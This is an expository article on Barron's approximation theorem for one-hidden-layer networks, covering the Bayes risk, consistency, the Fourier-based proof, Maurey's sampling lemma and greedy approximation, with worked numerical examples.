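# Barron's approximation theorem, infinite-width networks and proofs that network classifiers reach the Bayes risk

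## Classification, the Bayes risk and networks with one hidden layer

Barron's approximation theorem bounds the size of the neural network needed to approximate a given function. Andrew Barron (1993) proved in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that a network with $m$ hidden units can reach a squared error of order $1/m$, whatever the number of inputs, if the function's Fourier transform satisfies one condition. Later authors rewrote his argument as an exact formula that expresses a function as a network with infinitely many units, and used it to prove that trained classifiers approach the Bayes risk, the lowest error any classifier can have.

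### Noisy labels and the Bayes risk

Binary classification is the task of predicting one of two labels, $Y = +1$ or $Y = -1$, from an input $X$, which is a vector of $d$ numbers. A hospital might want to predict from a few measurements whether a patient has a certain disease. The measurements rarely settle the matter, since two patients with identical readings can turn out differently, so the theory treats the pair $(X, Y)$ as random. Two things describe its distribution. One is $\mu$, the distribution of the inputs, which records how often each kind of input turns up. The other is the conditional probability that the label is $+1$ given the input,

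$$\eta(x) = P(Y = +1 \mid X = x).$$

A classifier is any function $g$ from inputs to labels, and its risk is $P(g(X) \neq Y)$, the probability that it mislabels a new input $X$ whose label is $Y$.

Someone who knew $\eta$ could write down the best classifier at once. At an input $x$, the prediction $+1$ is wrong with probability $1 - \eta(x)$ and the prediction $-1$ is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$. The Bayes classifier makes the safer of the two predictions, so it predicts $+1$ exactly when $\eta(x) \ge 1/2$. Its risk is the Bayes risk,

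$$L^* = E\big[\min(\eta(X),\, 1 - \eta(X))\big].$$

No classifier does better than the Bayes classifier at any single input, so none does better on average. The excess risk of a classifier is its risk minus the Bayes risk $L^*$.

A toy problem has three possible inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with probability $1/3$. The last two columns concern the logistic loss, discussed below.

| Input | $\eta$ | Bayes prediction | Probability of error | Best output for the logistic loss | Expected logistic loss |
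|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 | $+1$ | 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.325 |
| $b$ | 0.6 | $+1$ | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.673 |
| $c$ | 0.2 | $-1$ | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.500 |

The Bayes risk is $(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 \approx 0.233$. More data or computing cannot lower it, because the labels themselves are noisy. A classifier that predicts $-1$ at $b$, the less likely label there, has risk $(0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 0.3$, an excess of 0.067. A mistake adds less risk the closer $\eta$ is to $1/2$, and the same mistake at $a$ would add 0.267.

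A network outputs a real number $f(x)$, and its sign serves as the prediction. The number of sign errors is a step function, which gradient methods cannot descend, so training usually minimises a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$. This loss has its own Bayes risk, which Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, define as the infimum of the expected loss over all measurable functions, meaning all functions except pathological ones. Minimising the expected loss separately at each input $x$ gives the best output, $\ln\big(\eta(x)/(1 - \eta(x))\big)$. Its sign agrees with the Bayes classifier, and its average loss in the toy problem is about 0.50.

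Ji and colleagues argue that competing with every measurable function, rather than with the best member of a restricted family, simplifies much of the task. A function that nearly attains the logistic Bayes risk also recovers $\eta$, and its sign nearly attains the Bayes risk for classification. Minimising the number of errors within a restricted family, by contrast, faces known computational and statistical obstructions.

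### Consistency

In practice nobody knows $\mu$ or $\eta$, and a learning rule has to work from $n$ independent examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The classifier it produces has a risk $L_n$, which is random because the examples are. The rule is weakly consistent for a given distribution if the expected value of $L_n$ tends to $L^*$ as $n$ grows, and strongly consistent if $L_n$ tends to $L^*$ with probability one. It is universally consistent if the convergence holds for every distribution of $(X, Y)$, but *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) uses "consistent" alone to mean universally consistent.

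In the toy problem, a rule that predicts the label of one earlier example with the same input errs whenever two independent draws of the label disagree, which happens with probability $2\eta(1 - \eta)$. That probability is 0.18, 0.48 and 0.32 at the three inputs, so the risk is 0.327 however many examples accumulate. The risk of a majority vote over all earlier examples with the same input converges to the Bayes risk, 0.233. When inputs vary continuously, the same input may never occur twice, so a rule has to use the labels of nearby points. Nobody knew whether any universally consistent rule existed until 1977, when Charles Stone proved that a vote among the $k$ nearest examples is one, provided $k$ tends to infinity and $k/n$ tends to zero.

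Universal consistency does not guarantee any rate of convergence. By the no-free-lunch theorem in Cesa-Bianchi's notes, for any learning algorithm and any sequence that starts below a fixed constant and decreases to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with Bayes risk zero on which the expected risk stays above the sequence at every sample size. Proving a rate therefore requires assumptions about the distribution. If $\eta$ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs, the typical rate is $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.1 of the Bayes risk with ten input variables then takes about $10^{11}$ examples. This exponential dependence on $d$ is called the curse of dimensionality, and Barron's condition attracts interest mainly because it might avoid this dependence.

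### Three sources of error

A trained network can miss the Bayes risk for quite different reasons, and Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate them. Let $R$ denote the risk for the chosen loss and $f^*$ the function with the lowest risk of all. Fix a family of candidate functions, say all networks of a certain width. Within it, let $f_F$ have the lowest true risk, and let $f_n$ have the lowest average loss on the training data. Choosing $f_n$ is what the literature calls empirical risk minimisation. A real algorithm stops somewhere short of $f_n$, at a function $\tilde f_n$. The expected excess risk is then

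$$\underbrace{E[R(f_F) - R(f^*)]}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E[R(f_n) - R(f_F)]}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E[R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)]}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

A larger family lowers the approximation error but typically raises the estimation error, because there are more ways to fit random quirks of the sample. More data lowers the estimation error. Stopping the algorithm earlier raises the optimisation error but saves computing time, which can be used to process more examples.

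Barron's theorem bears on the approximation error alone. It establishes that a good network of width $m$ exists, and involves neither data nor training. (It also measures error as squared distance from a target function, so one needs a further inequality to reach classification error.)

A vanishing approximation error is not enough for consistency, as Cesa-Bianchi shows with decision trees, which classify inputs by cutting the input space into boxes. The inputs fall in a light square with probability $\varepsilon$ and in a heavy square with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. In the heavy square the labels form a two-by-two chessboard, so no single cut there reduces the error. In the light square the labels alternate in ever narrower strips, so some cut always reduces the error a little. A greedy algorithm that always makes the most useful cut therefore keeps cutting the light square forever,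 and its risk never drops below $(1 - \varepsilon)/2$, although the Bayes risk is zero and a tree of modest size gets close to it. The algorithm chooses cuts by their true risk, so there is no estimation error, and the failure is an optimisation error in the formula above.

*Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) uses a slightly different split, where any reference function in the family can replace $f_F$. The proof then needs only one simple function with low risk, which need not be the best in the family. Results about trained networks rely heavily on this freedom.

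### Networks with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} c_k\, \varphi(a_k \cdot x + b_k).$$

Each term $\varphi(a_k \cdot x + b_k)$ is a hidden unit, and the number $m$ of units is the width. The vector $a_k$ and the number $b_k$ are the unit's inner weights, the coefficient $c_k$ is its outer weight, and $\varphi$ is a fixed function of one variable.

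A sigmoidal $\varphi$ is bounded, with $\varphi(z) \to 0$ as $z \to -\infty$ and $\varphi(z) \to 1$ as $z \to \infty$. The logistic curve $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the usual smooth example. A threshold unit outputs 1 when $a \cdot x + b \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, so it marks one side of a flat boundary (a line if $d = 2$, a plane if $d = 3$). A smooth sigmoidal unit approaches a threshold unit as its weights grow. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0, a \cdot x + b)$. It is unbounded and so not sigmoidal, but $\max(0, z) - \max(0, z - 1)$ is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Any theorem about sigmoidal units that covers the ramp therefore also holds for ReLU networks of twice the width.

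With a single input variable, such sums can approximate a function by a staircase of threshold units, each of which adds the change in the function since the previous step. Telgarsky shows that if the slope of the function never exceeds $\rho$ on the interval from 0 to 1, then $\rho/\varepsilon$ units, rounded up, keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere. For a slope of at most 5 and an error of 0.1, 50 units are enough.

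The staircase construction fails with more than one variable, because a threshold unit changes the sum on an entire half of the space and cannot raise it over just one small box. A second hidden layer can combine units into boxes, but the number of boxes needed is exponential in $d$. Filling the unit cube with boxes of side 0.1 takes 10 boxes in one dimension and $10^{10}$ in ten.

### Waves and average squared error

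Barron's condition, and the classical proofs as well, depend on writing a function as a sum of waves. A wave in $d$ dimensions is a function such as $\cos(\omega \cdot x + \theta)$. It varies only along the direction of the vector $\omega$, and the length $|\omega|$ is its frequency, which sets how fast it oscillates. The Fourier transform $\hat f$ lists how much of each wave a function contains:

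$$f(x) = \int e^{i\omega \cdot x} \hat f(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

Here $e^{i\omega \cdot x} = \cos(\omega \cdot x) + i \sin(\omega \cdot x)$. The size of the complex number $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$, and its angle is the shift $\theta(\omega)$. For a real function the imaginary parts cancel, which leaves $f(x) = \int |\hat f(\omega)| \cos(\omega \cdot x + \theta(\omega))\, d\omega$. For example, the bell curve $e^{-x^2/(2s^2)}$ in one dimension has $\hat f(\omega) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$, so its frequencies are mostly of size $1/s$ or less, and a narrower curve needs higher frequencies.

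One also has to decide what "close" means. The uniform distance between $f$ and $g$ is the largest gap $|f(x) - g(x)|$ over the whole region. The $L^2(\mu)$ distance is the root of the average squared gap, with the average running over inputs as they actually occur:

$$\|f - g\|_{L^2(\mu)}^2 = \int (f(x) - g(x))^2\, d\mu(x).$$

If someone estimates the three values of $\eta$ in the toy problem as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the uniform distance from the truth is 0.1 and the squared $L^2(\mu)$ distance is $(0.01 + 0.01 + 0)/3 \approx 0.0067$. A large error at an input that almost never occurs makes the uniform distance large but hardly changes the $L^2(\mu)$ distance. Barron measures error by the squared $L^2(\mu)$ distance.

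### The universal approximation theorems of 1989

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that networks with one hidden layer and any continuous sigmoidal activation $\varphi$ can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube uniformly to within any $\varepsilon > 0$. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same on every compact (closed and bounded) set for any non-decreasing sigmoidal $\varphi$, including discontinuous ones such as threshold functions. Cybenko's theorem does not require $\varphi$ to be non-decreasing.

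Since $\eta$ need not be continuous, the more useful half of the theorem by Hornik and colleagues for classification is the one about measurable functions. For every input distribution $\mu$ and every measurable target, some network is close to the target except on a set of inputs of small probability. If the inputs lie in a compact set, networks also come arbitrarily close in $L^2(\mu)$ to any target in that space. Cybenko proves a similar result for decision regions. If the cube is divided into finitely many measurable pieces, some network matches the labelling of the pieces to within $\varepsilon$ except on a set of volume at most $\varepsilon$. Such an exceptional set is unavoidable because a continuous network cannot jump at a boundary.

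The proof by Hornik and colleagues goes through cosines, and Telgarsky gives a short version of it. Start with networks whose units are cosines. Since

$$\cos y \cos z = \tfrac12\big[\cos(y + z) + \cos(y - z)\big],$$

the product of two such networks is again such a network. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a generalisation of the fact that polynomials approximate every continuous function, then applies. It covers any family of continuous functions that is closed under sums and products, can tell any two points apart and does not vanish at any point. So cosine networks approximate every continuous function on a compact set. Finally, replace each cosine by a staircase of sigmoidal units. Only a bounded stretch of each cosine matters, because the inputs are bounded, and there are finitely many cosines, so the errors of the staircases can share out whatever tolerance remains.

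Cybenko argued by contradiction. If networks could not approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem there would be a nonzero signed measure on the cube against which every unit integrates to zero. Making the units steeper turns them into step functions in the limit, so this measure assigns zero to every half-space. Its integrals against sines and cosines are then also zero, so the measure must be zero, which is a contradiction.

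Neither proof yields a useful count of units. In the cosine proof, one can count the steps of each staircase. A cosine has slope at most 1, so threshold units need about $2M/\varepsilon$ steps to follow it from $-M$ to $M$ with error $\varepsilon$. But the Stone–Weierstrass theorem doesn't limit how many cosines there are or how fast they oscillate. Hornik and colleagues wrote that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or a random relation between input and target, which roughly correspond to estimation and optimisation error, approximation error and Bayes risk. They left to future research how the number of units must grow with accuracy and with the input dimension. Cybenko suspected that the great majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality, and asked which properties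 of the target function determine the number. Four years later, Barron answered that it depends on the average size of the frequencies in the function's Fourier transform, weighted by their strength.

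## Barron's 1993 theorem and its proof

### The statement

The average in Barron's answer is the Barron constant,

$$C_f = \int |\omega|\, |\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega.$$

$C_f$ is the sum of the strengths of all the waves in $f$, each multiplied by its frequency. Doubling the height of $f$ doubles $C_f$. Squeezing $f$ to half its width also doubles $C_f$, because it doubles every frequency. If $C_f$ is finite, $f$ has a continuous gradient with Fourier transform $i\omega \hat f(\omega)$, so $C_f$ is also the total strength of the waves in the gradient, and the slope of $f$ never exceeds $C_f$.

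Barron proved the following. Let $C_f$ be finite, let $\varphi$ be any sigmoidal function, and let $\mu$ be any probability measure on the ball of radius $r$ around the origin. Then for every $m \ge 1$ there is a network $f_m$ with $m$ hidden units of type $\varphi$ such that

$$\int (f(x) - f_m(x))^2\, d\mu(x) \le \frac{(2rC_f)^2}{m}.$$

The constant term of the network can be $c_0 = f(0)$, and its outer weights can satisfy $\sum_k |c_k| \le 2rC_f$.

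The network is chosen after the measure $\mu$, so it may depend on $\mu$. The measure can be the true distribution of the inputs, or it can put weight $1/n$ on each of $n$ training inputs. In the second case, the left side is the average squared error on the training set if the observed values are exact values of $f$.

The dimension $d$ does not appear in the exponent of $m$, but it can still affect the bound through $C_f$, which grows exponentially with $d$ for some functions. A network of width $m$ has $(d+2)m + 1$ adjustable parameters, so for a fixed width the parameter count grows linearly with $d$.

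Barron's general version relaxes two assumptions in ways that matter for the examples below. First, the strengths may form a measure instead of a density $\hat f(\omega)$, so a single frequency can have nonzero weight. This allows $f$ to be a pure cosine, which has no Fourier transform in the ordinary sense. Second, the ball can be replaced by any bounded set $B$ that contains the origin, with $r|\omega|$ replaced by the largest value of $|\omega \cdot x|$ over $x$ in $B$. For the cube of points whose coordinates all lie between $-r$ and $r$, that value is $r$ times the sum of the absolute coordinates of $\omega$. Only the values of $f$ on $B$ matter, so any extension of $f$ to the whole space that has a finite constant gives a valid bound.

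Shortly before publication, Barron added a note that improves the bound to $(rC_f)^2/m$ for sigmoidal functions with values between 0 and 1. This halves the bound on the root-mean-square error and cuts the number of units needed for a given accuracy to a quarter.

### Writing the function as an average of waves

The proof has two parts. The first shows that $f - f(0)$ is a limit of weighted averages of single units, each with an outer weight of at most $2rC_f$ in size. These averages may involve very many units. The second part replaces any such average by a plain average of only $m$ units, with a root-mean-square error of order $1/\sqrt m$. The set of all weighted averages of members of a set $G$ is called the convex hull of $G$. Recent expositions, including Berzal's *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), present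 the theorem in terms of convex hulls.

Begin with $f$ as an integral of cosines with strengths $|\hat f(\omega)|$ and shifts $\theta(\omega)$. Subtracting the same formula at $x = 0$ gives

$$f(x) - f(0) = \int \big[\cos(\omega \cdot x + \theta(\omega)) - \cos\theta(\omega)\big]\, |\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega.$$

Now multiply and divide by $|\omega|$, and also by $C_f$:

$$f(x) - f(0) = \int g_\omega(x)\, \lambda(\omega)\, d\omega,$$

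$$g_\omega(x) = \frac{C_f}{|\omega|}\big[\cos(\omega \cdot x + \theta(\omega)) - \cos\theta(\omega)\big], \qquad \lambda(\omega) = \frac{|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|}{C_f}.$$

The function $\lambda$ is nonnegative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability density on frequencies. For a frequency $\omega$ drawn at random from $\lambda$, the expected value of the wave $g_\omega(x)$ is $f(x) - f(0)$.

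The waves are also bounded. The slope of the cosine is at most 1, so the bracket is at most $|\omega \cdot x|$ in size, which is at most $r|\omega|$ on the ball. Hence $|g_\omega(x)| \le rC_f$ for every frequency. Subtracting $f(0)$ is needed at low frequencies, where dividing the wave itself by a tiny $|\omega|$ would make it very large. The wave is almost constant over the ball, so the difference between its values at $x$ and at 0 is also tiny. At high frequencies the bracket can be as large as 2, but dividing by $|\omega|$ shrinks it.

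Applying the second part of the proof here would already give networks with cosine units and squared error at most $(rC_f)^2/m$. Lee Jones had a similar result for such networks, assuming that $\int |\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega$ is finite, a condition weaker than Barron's at high frequencies and stronger at low ones. *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (2021), which surveys the later history, credits the rate to Jones for cosine units and to Barron for sigmoidal ones.

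### Turning waves into steps, and steps into sigmoids

Each wave $g_\omega$ varies only along the direction of $\omega$. Write $z = \omega \cdot x/|\omega|$ for the position along that direction, which lies between $-r$ and $r$. The wave becomes a function of one variable,

$$h(z) = \frac{C_f}{|\omega|}\big[\cos(|\omega| z + \theta) - \cos\theta\big],$$

with $h(0) = 0$ and slope at most $C_f$. A staircase can follow it as closely as one likes. Choose points $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_k = r$ and use, for positive $z$,

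$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[h(t_i) - h(t_{i-1})\big]\, \mathbf 1\{z \ge t_i\}.$$

For negative $z$, a second set of steps, facing the other way, starts at 0 and moves left. Every term is a threshold unit. Because the slope is at most $C_f$, the absolute step heights on each side of 0 add up to at most $rC_f$, so the total is at most $2rC_f$, however fine the staircase.

This total does not depend on the frequency either. A wave of frequency 1,000 rises and falls about a thousand times as often as a wave of frequency 1, but the factor $1/|\omega|$ makes its amplitude a thousand times smaller. The classical cosine proofs had no control over the number of cosines or the number of steps in each. Here only the total weight matters, because the sampling step will discard nearly all of the units.

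The staircase is a weighted average of threshold units. Each unit has outer weight $+2rC_f$ if the staircase goes up there and $-2rC_f$ if it goes down, and its probability in the average is $|h(t_i) - h(t_{i-1})|/(2rC_f)$. These probabilities add up to at most 1, and any probability left over goes to the zero function. So each wave is a limit of weighted averages of threshold units with outer weight at most $2rC_f$ in absolute value. Since $f - f(0)$ is an average of waves, it is such a limit too.

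Finally, the proof replaces the steps with sigmoids. As the scale $s$ grows, $\varphi(s(z - t))$ tends to 0 for $z < t$ and to 1 for $z > t$. At $z = t$ it stays at $\varphi(0)$, which may differ from the step's value. If $\mu$ has a density, the inputs with $z = t$ have probability zero, so this mismatch does not affect the error. But $\mu$ may concentrate on a few points, as it does when it describes a training set, and a step might fall on one of them. Barron therefore allows steps only at positions that have probability zero. This excludes at most countably many positions for each direction, so the staircases can still approximate just as well. The sigmoids then converge to the steps in $L^2(\mu)$ as $s$ grows.

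The argument uses only that $\varphi$ is bounded and has the limits 0 and 1. Other activation functions need other arguments, and for some of them the best rate is still being researched. In 2020 Jonathan Siegel and Jinchao Xu proved rates for general activation functions and conjectured that one of these rates could be improved to Barron's $1/\sqrt m$ for the root-mean-square error. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) takes up that question.

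### The sampling lemma

The remaining step is to replace a huge weighted average of units with an average of $m$ of them. It uses a lemma of the French mathematician Bernard Maurey, who did not publish it, but Pisier (1981) did, in *Remarques sur un résultat non publié de B. Maurey*. The lemma concerns a Hilbert space, a space of vectors or functions with an inner product, which defines length and angle. Here the space is $L^2(\mu)$, the inner product is $\langle g, h\rangle = \int g h\, d\mu$, and $\|g\|^2 = \langle g, g\rangle$ is the average of $g^2$.

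Suppose that $V$ is a random element of the space with mean $F$ and that $\|V\| \le b$ always. Then, by the lemma, some $m$ possible values of $V$ have an average within $b/\sqrt m$ of $F$.

For the proof, draw $V_1, \dots, V_m$ independently. Then

$$E\Big\|\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m V_i - F\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} E\langle V_i - F,\, V_j - F\rangle.$$

For $i \ne j$ the two factors are independent and each has mean zero, so the term vanishes. The $m$ terms with $i = j$ are all equal, which leaves

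$$\frac1m E\|V - F\|^2 = \frac1m\big(E\|V\|^2 - \|F\|^2\big) \le \frac{b^2 - \|F\|^2}{m}.$$

The average squared error over all draws is at most this number, so the squared error of at least one draw is also at most this number, which completes the proof.

The error bound in the lemma depends on the number of units sampled, not on the dimension of the space or the number of units in the original average, which can be infinite. Opinion polls work on the same principle, since their margin of error depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the population. Maurey's rate also holds outside Hilbert spaces. *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* gives it for errors measured by the average of $|f - f_m|^p$ with any finite $p \ge 2$.

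To finish the proof, let $V$ be a random unit $\gamma\varphi(a \cdot x + b)$ drawn from a weighted average that approximates $F = f - f(0)$. If $\varphi$ takes values between 0 and 1, every such unit has norm at most $2rC_f$. The lemma then gives $m$ units whose average has squared error at most $((2rC_f)^2 - \|F\|^2)/m$, plus an arbitrarily small error from the limits taken earlier. If $\|F\| > 0$, that extra error can be made small enough to keep the total at most $(2rC_f)^2/m$. If $\|F\| = 0$, then $f$ is constant $\mu$-almost everywhere and there is nothing to prove. Averaging divides each outer weight by $m$, so the absolute values of the $m$ weights sum to at most $2rC_f$. If the sigmoidal function takes values outside the interval from 0 to 1, Barron samples $m$ threshold units and then replaces them with steep sigmoids.

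The factor-two improvement comes from halving the largest possible norm of the units. A unit with values between 0 and 1 can be shifted down by $1/2$ to take values between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. The shifts change only the constant term $c_0$, so networks of shifted units compute the same functions. But the largest possible norm falls from $2rC_f$ to $rC_f$, so the lemma gives the bound $(rC_f)^2/m$. However, $c_0$ is no longer $f(0)$.

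Someone who knew $\hat f$ could construct the network by drawing frequencies from $\lambda$ and then thresholds at random. By Markov's inequality, such a network has at most twice the average squared error with probability at least one half, so a few attempts would be enough. A learner who sees only the values of $f$ at a few points cannot make these draws, because it does not know $\hat f$.

### A single wave and a Gaussian

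The simplest function to test is a single wave, $f(x) = a\cos(\omega_0 \cdot x)$. It is the sum of two complex waves with frequencies $\omega_0$ and $-\omega_0$ and strength $|a|/2$ each, so its Barron constant is

$$C_f = \tfrac{|a|}{2}|\omega_0| + \tfrac{|a|}{2}|\omega_0| = |a|\,|\omega_0|.$$

The first bound on the squared error, $(2r|a||\omega_0|)^2/m$, does not depend on the dimension. To keep the bound the same, the number of units $m$ must grow in proportion to the square of the wave's height and the square of its frequency.

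The second example is the Gaussian $f(x) = e^{-|x|^2/2}$ in $d$ dimensions. Its Fourier transform is $\hat f(\omega) = (2\pi)^{-d/2} e^{-|\omega|^2/2}$, which is also the probability density of $d$ independent standard normal variables. The Barron constant is therefore the expected length of a standard normal vector, and since the mean of a quantity is at most the root of its mean square,

$$C_f = E|\omega| \le \sqrt{E|\omega|^2} = \sqrt d.$$

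The inequality is nearly tight when $d$ is large. For $d = 100$, the exact value is about 9.97 and the bound is 10.

The table gives the number of units that guarantees a squared error of 0.01, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

| Function | Radius $r$ | Value used for $C_f$ | Units, first bound | Units, improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos(\omega_0 \cdot x)$ with $\lvert\omega_0\rvert = 10$, any $d$ | 1 | 10 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
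| Gaussian, $d = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| Gaussian, $d = 10$ | 1 | 3.16 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Gaussian, $d = 100$ | 1 | 10 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Gaussian, $d = 100$ | 10 | 10 | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

For the Gaussian on the unit ball, the number of units grows in proportion to $d$, whereas the number of boxes in a grid would grow exponentially. A network with 100 inputs and 10,000 units has 1,020,001 parameters. The last row shows how much the radius matters. If each of 100 inputs is typically of size 1, then $|x|$ is typically about 10, so a ball that contains most of the data needs at least that radius.

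Both examples also show how loose the bound can be for a particular function. The single wave varies in only one direction, so a step function along that direction can approximate it. Since its slope is at most 10 over an interval of length 2, about 100 threshold units keep the error below 0.1 everywhere, which is a hundredth of the number the improved bound requires. Barron remarks that in one dimension the best bound for approximation by steps is $(rC_f/m)^2$, which falls as $1/m^2$. His theorem has an advantage when a function combines waves in many directions, so that no step function along a single direction can approximate it.

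The bound is even looser for the Gaussian in 100 dimensions. On the unit ball, the Gaussian's values lie between $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ and 1, so the constant 0.8, with no hidden units, has squared error at most 0.04 whatever $\mu$ is. The improved bound does not fall to 0.04 until $m$ reaches 2,500. If $\mu$ is uniform on the ball, nearly all of it lies close to the surface, where the Gaussian hardly varies, and the best constant has squared error below 0.0001. The theorem covers every function with a given $C_f$ and every $\mu$ on the ball, so its bounds are guarantees for the worst combination and poor estimates of the width that a given problem needs.

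The number of input coordinates plays no role anywhere in the proof, and Barron extends the theorem to inputs with infinitely many. An input can then be a whole signal $x(t)$ on the time interval from 0 to 1, and a unit computes $\varphi\big(\int a(t)x(t)\,dt + b\big)$. His example is

$$f(x) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 x(s)\,x(t)\,R(s,t)\,ds\,dt\Big),$$

where $R$ is the covariance function of a Gaussian random signal with variance 1 at every time. The random signal takes over the role of the frequency $\omega$, its expected squared length is 1, and so $C_f \le 1$. On the unit ball of signals, $m$ units reach a squared error of $4/m$. The finite-dimensional Gaussian had $C_f$ near $\sqrt d$ because each of its $d$ coordinates contributed a variance of 1, whereas here the total is 1.

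### Keeping the inner weights bounded

The theorem bounds the outer weights but not the inner weights. The proof needs unbounded inner weights because it approximates step functions with increasingly steep sigmoids. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook that proves the theorem for the uniform distribution on the unit ball, points out that the argument also uses arbitrarily high frequencies, so no constant bounds all the weights. A search over an unbounded set of weights is harder, steep sigmoids have large gradients, and many bounds on estimation error require weights from a bounded set.

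Barron therefore asks how steep the units must be. He considers units $\varphi(\tau(a \cdot x + b))$ with $|a \cdot x| \le 1$ on the ball and $|b| \le 1$, so that the single number $\tau$ sets the steepness. If $\varphi$ takes values between 0 and 1, some network of $m$ such units has root-mean-square error at most

$$2rC_f\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \delta_\tau\Big), \qquad \delta_\tau = \inf_{0 < \varepsilon \le 1/2}\Big\{2\varepsilon + \sup_{|z| \ge \varepsilon}\big|\varphi(\tau z) - \mathbf 1\{z > 0\}\big|\Big\}.$$

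The quantity $\delta_\tau$ measures how poorly a sigmoid of steepness $\tau$ approximates a step. The approximation is always poor near the jump, so the term $2\varepsilon$ accounts for a window of half-width $\varepsilon$ around it. The supremum is the largest difference between the two functions outside this window. For threshold units, $\delta_\tau$ is zero and the bound reduces to that of the original theorem.

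For the logistic function, the difference outside the window is at most $e^{-\tau\varepsilon}$. Choosing $\varepsilon = (\ln\tau)/\tau$ makes this $1/\tau$, so $\delta_\tau \le (1 + 2\ln\tau)/\tau$. The extra error is of the same order as $1/\sqrt m$ if $\tau$ is about $\sqrt m \ln m$, so the bound keeps its $1/\sqrt m$ rate only if the permitted weights grow with the network. With 10,000 units, the steepness $\tau$ is about 920 and the bracket in the bound is about 0.026 instead of 0.01, so the guaranteed root-mean-square error is 2.6 times as large as with unlimited weights.

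### Adding one unit at a time

The sampling lemma chooses all $m$ units together, but a proof older than Barron's theorem reaches the same rate by adding them one at a time. In *A Simple Lemma on Greedy Approximation in Hilbert Space*, Jones (1992) obtained a root-mean-square error of order $1/\sqrt m$ for a greedy procedure, which makes the best available choice at each step and never revisits it. Barron and Jones noticed that this result would apply to neural networks if the target lay in the closed convex hull of the units. Barron's paper grew out of the attempt to prove that it does, which the argument with waves and staircases achieves.

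Let $F$ be the target in the closed convex hull of a set $G$, and let every $g$ in $G$ have norm at most $b$. Start with the single element of $G$ closest to $F$. At step $m$, shrink the current approximation and mix in one new element,

$$f_m = \alpha f_{m-1} + (1 - \alpha)\, g,$$

choosing $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and $g$ in $G$ to make $\|f_m - F\|$ as small as possible. All earlier units keep their inner weights, and their outer weights shrink by the common factor $\alpha$.

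Write $e_m = \|f_m - F\|^2$ and $B = b^2 - \|F\|^2$. To see that a good $g$ always exists, suppose for simplicity that $F$ is exactly a weighted average of elements $g_k$. Expanding the square gives

$$\|\alpha(f_{m-1} - F) + (1-\alpha)(g - F)\|^2 = \alpha^2 e_{m-1} + (1-\alpha)^2\|g - F\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\langle f_{m-1} - F,\, g - F\rangle.$$

Now average over $g = g_k$ with the weights that produce $F$. The last term averages to zero, because the average of $g - F$ is zero, and the average of $\|g - F\|^2$ is at most $B$. At least one $g_k$ does no worse than the average, so

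$$e_m \le \alpha^2 e_{m-1} + (1 - \alpha)^2 B.$$

The best choice of $\alpha$ is $B/(B + e_{m-1})$, which turns the right side into $B e_{m-1}/(B + e_{m-1})$. Taking reciprocals makes the recursion transparent:

$$\frac{1}{e_m} \ge \frac{1}{e_{m-1}} + \frac{1}{B}.$$

Each new unit adds at least $1/B$ to the reciprocal of the error. The same averaging gives $e_1 \le B$ for the first unit, so $1/e_m \ge m/B$ and $e_m \le B/m$. This is the same bound as in the sampling lemma, including the constant. Barron refined Jones's argument to make the two bounds match.

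The final error is still at most $2B/m$ even if the new unit at each step $m$ only comes within $2B/(m(m+1))$ of the smallest possible squared error. Barron also gives a simpler rule, which picks the $g$ with the largest inner product with the current residual $F - f_{m-1}$ and has the bound $(2b)^2/m$. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the greedy construction as Frank–Wolfe sparsification, after a standard method for minimising a function over a convex set by moving towards one extreme point at a time.

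The greedy construction is attractive in practice because each search is small. With 100 inputs, a greedy step adjusts 103 numbers (100 inner weights, a threshold, an outer weight and $\alpha$), while fitting 10,000 units at once means adjusting about a million. But the error as a function of those 103 numbers still has many local minima, and the theorem requires each step to come close to the global one. Barron's theorem avoids the curse of dimensionality in the number of units, but he did not know of any algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for his class of functions in time polynomial in $d$.

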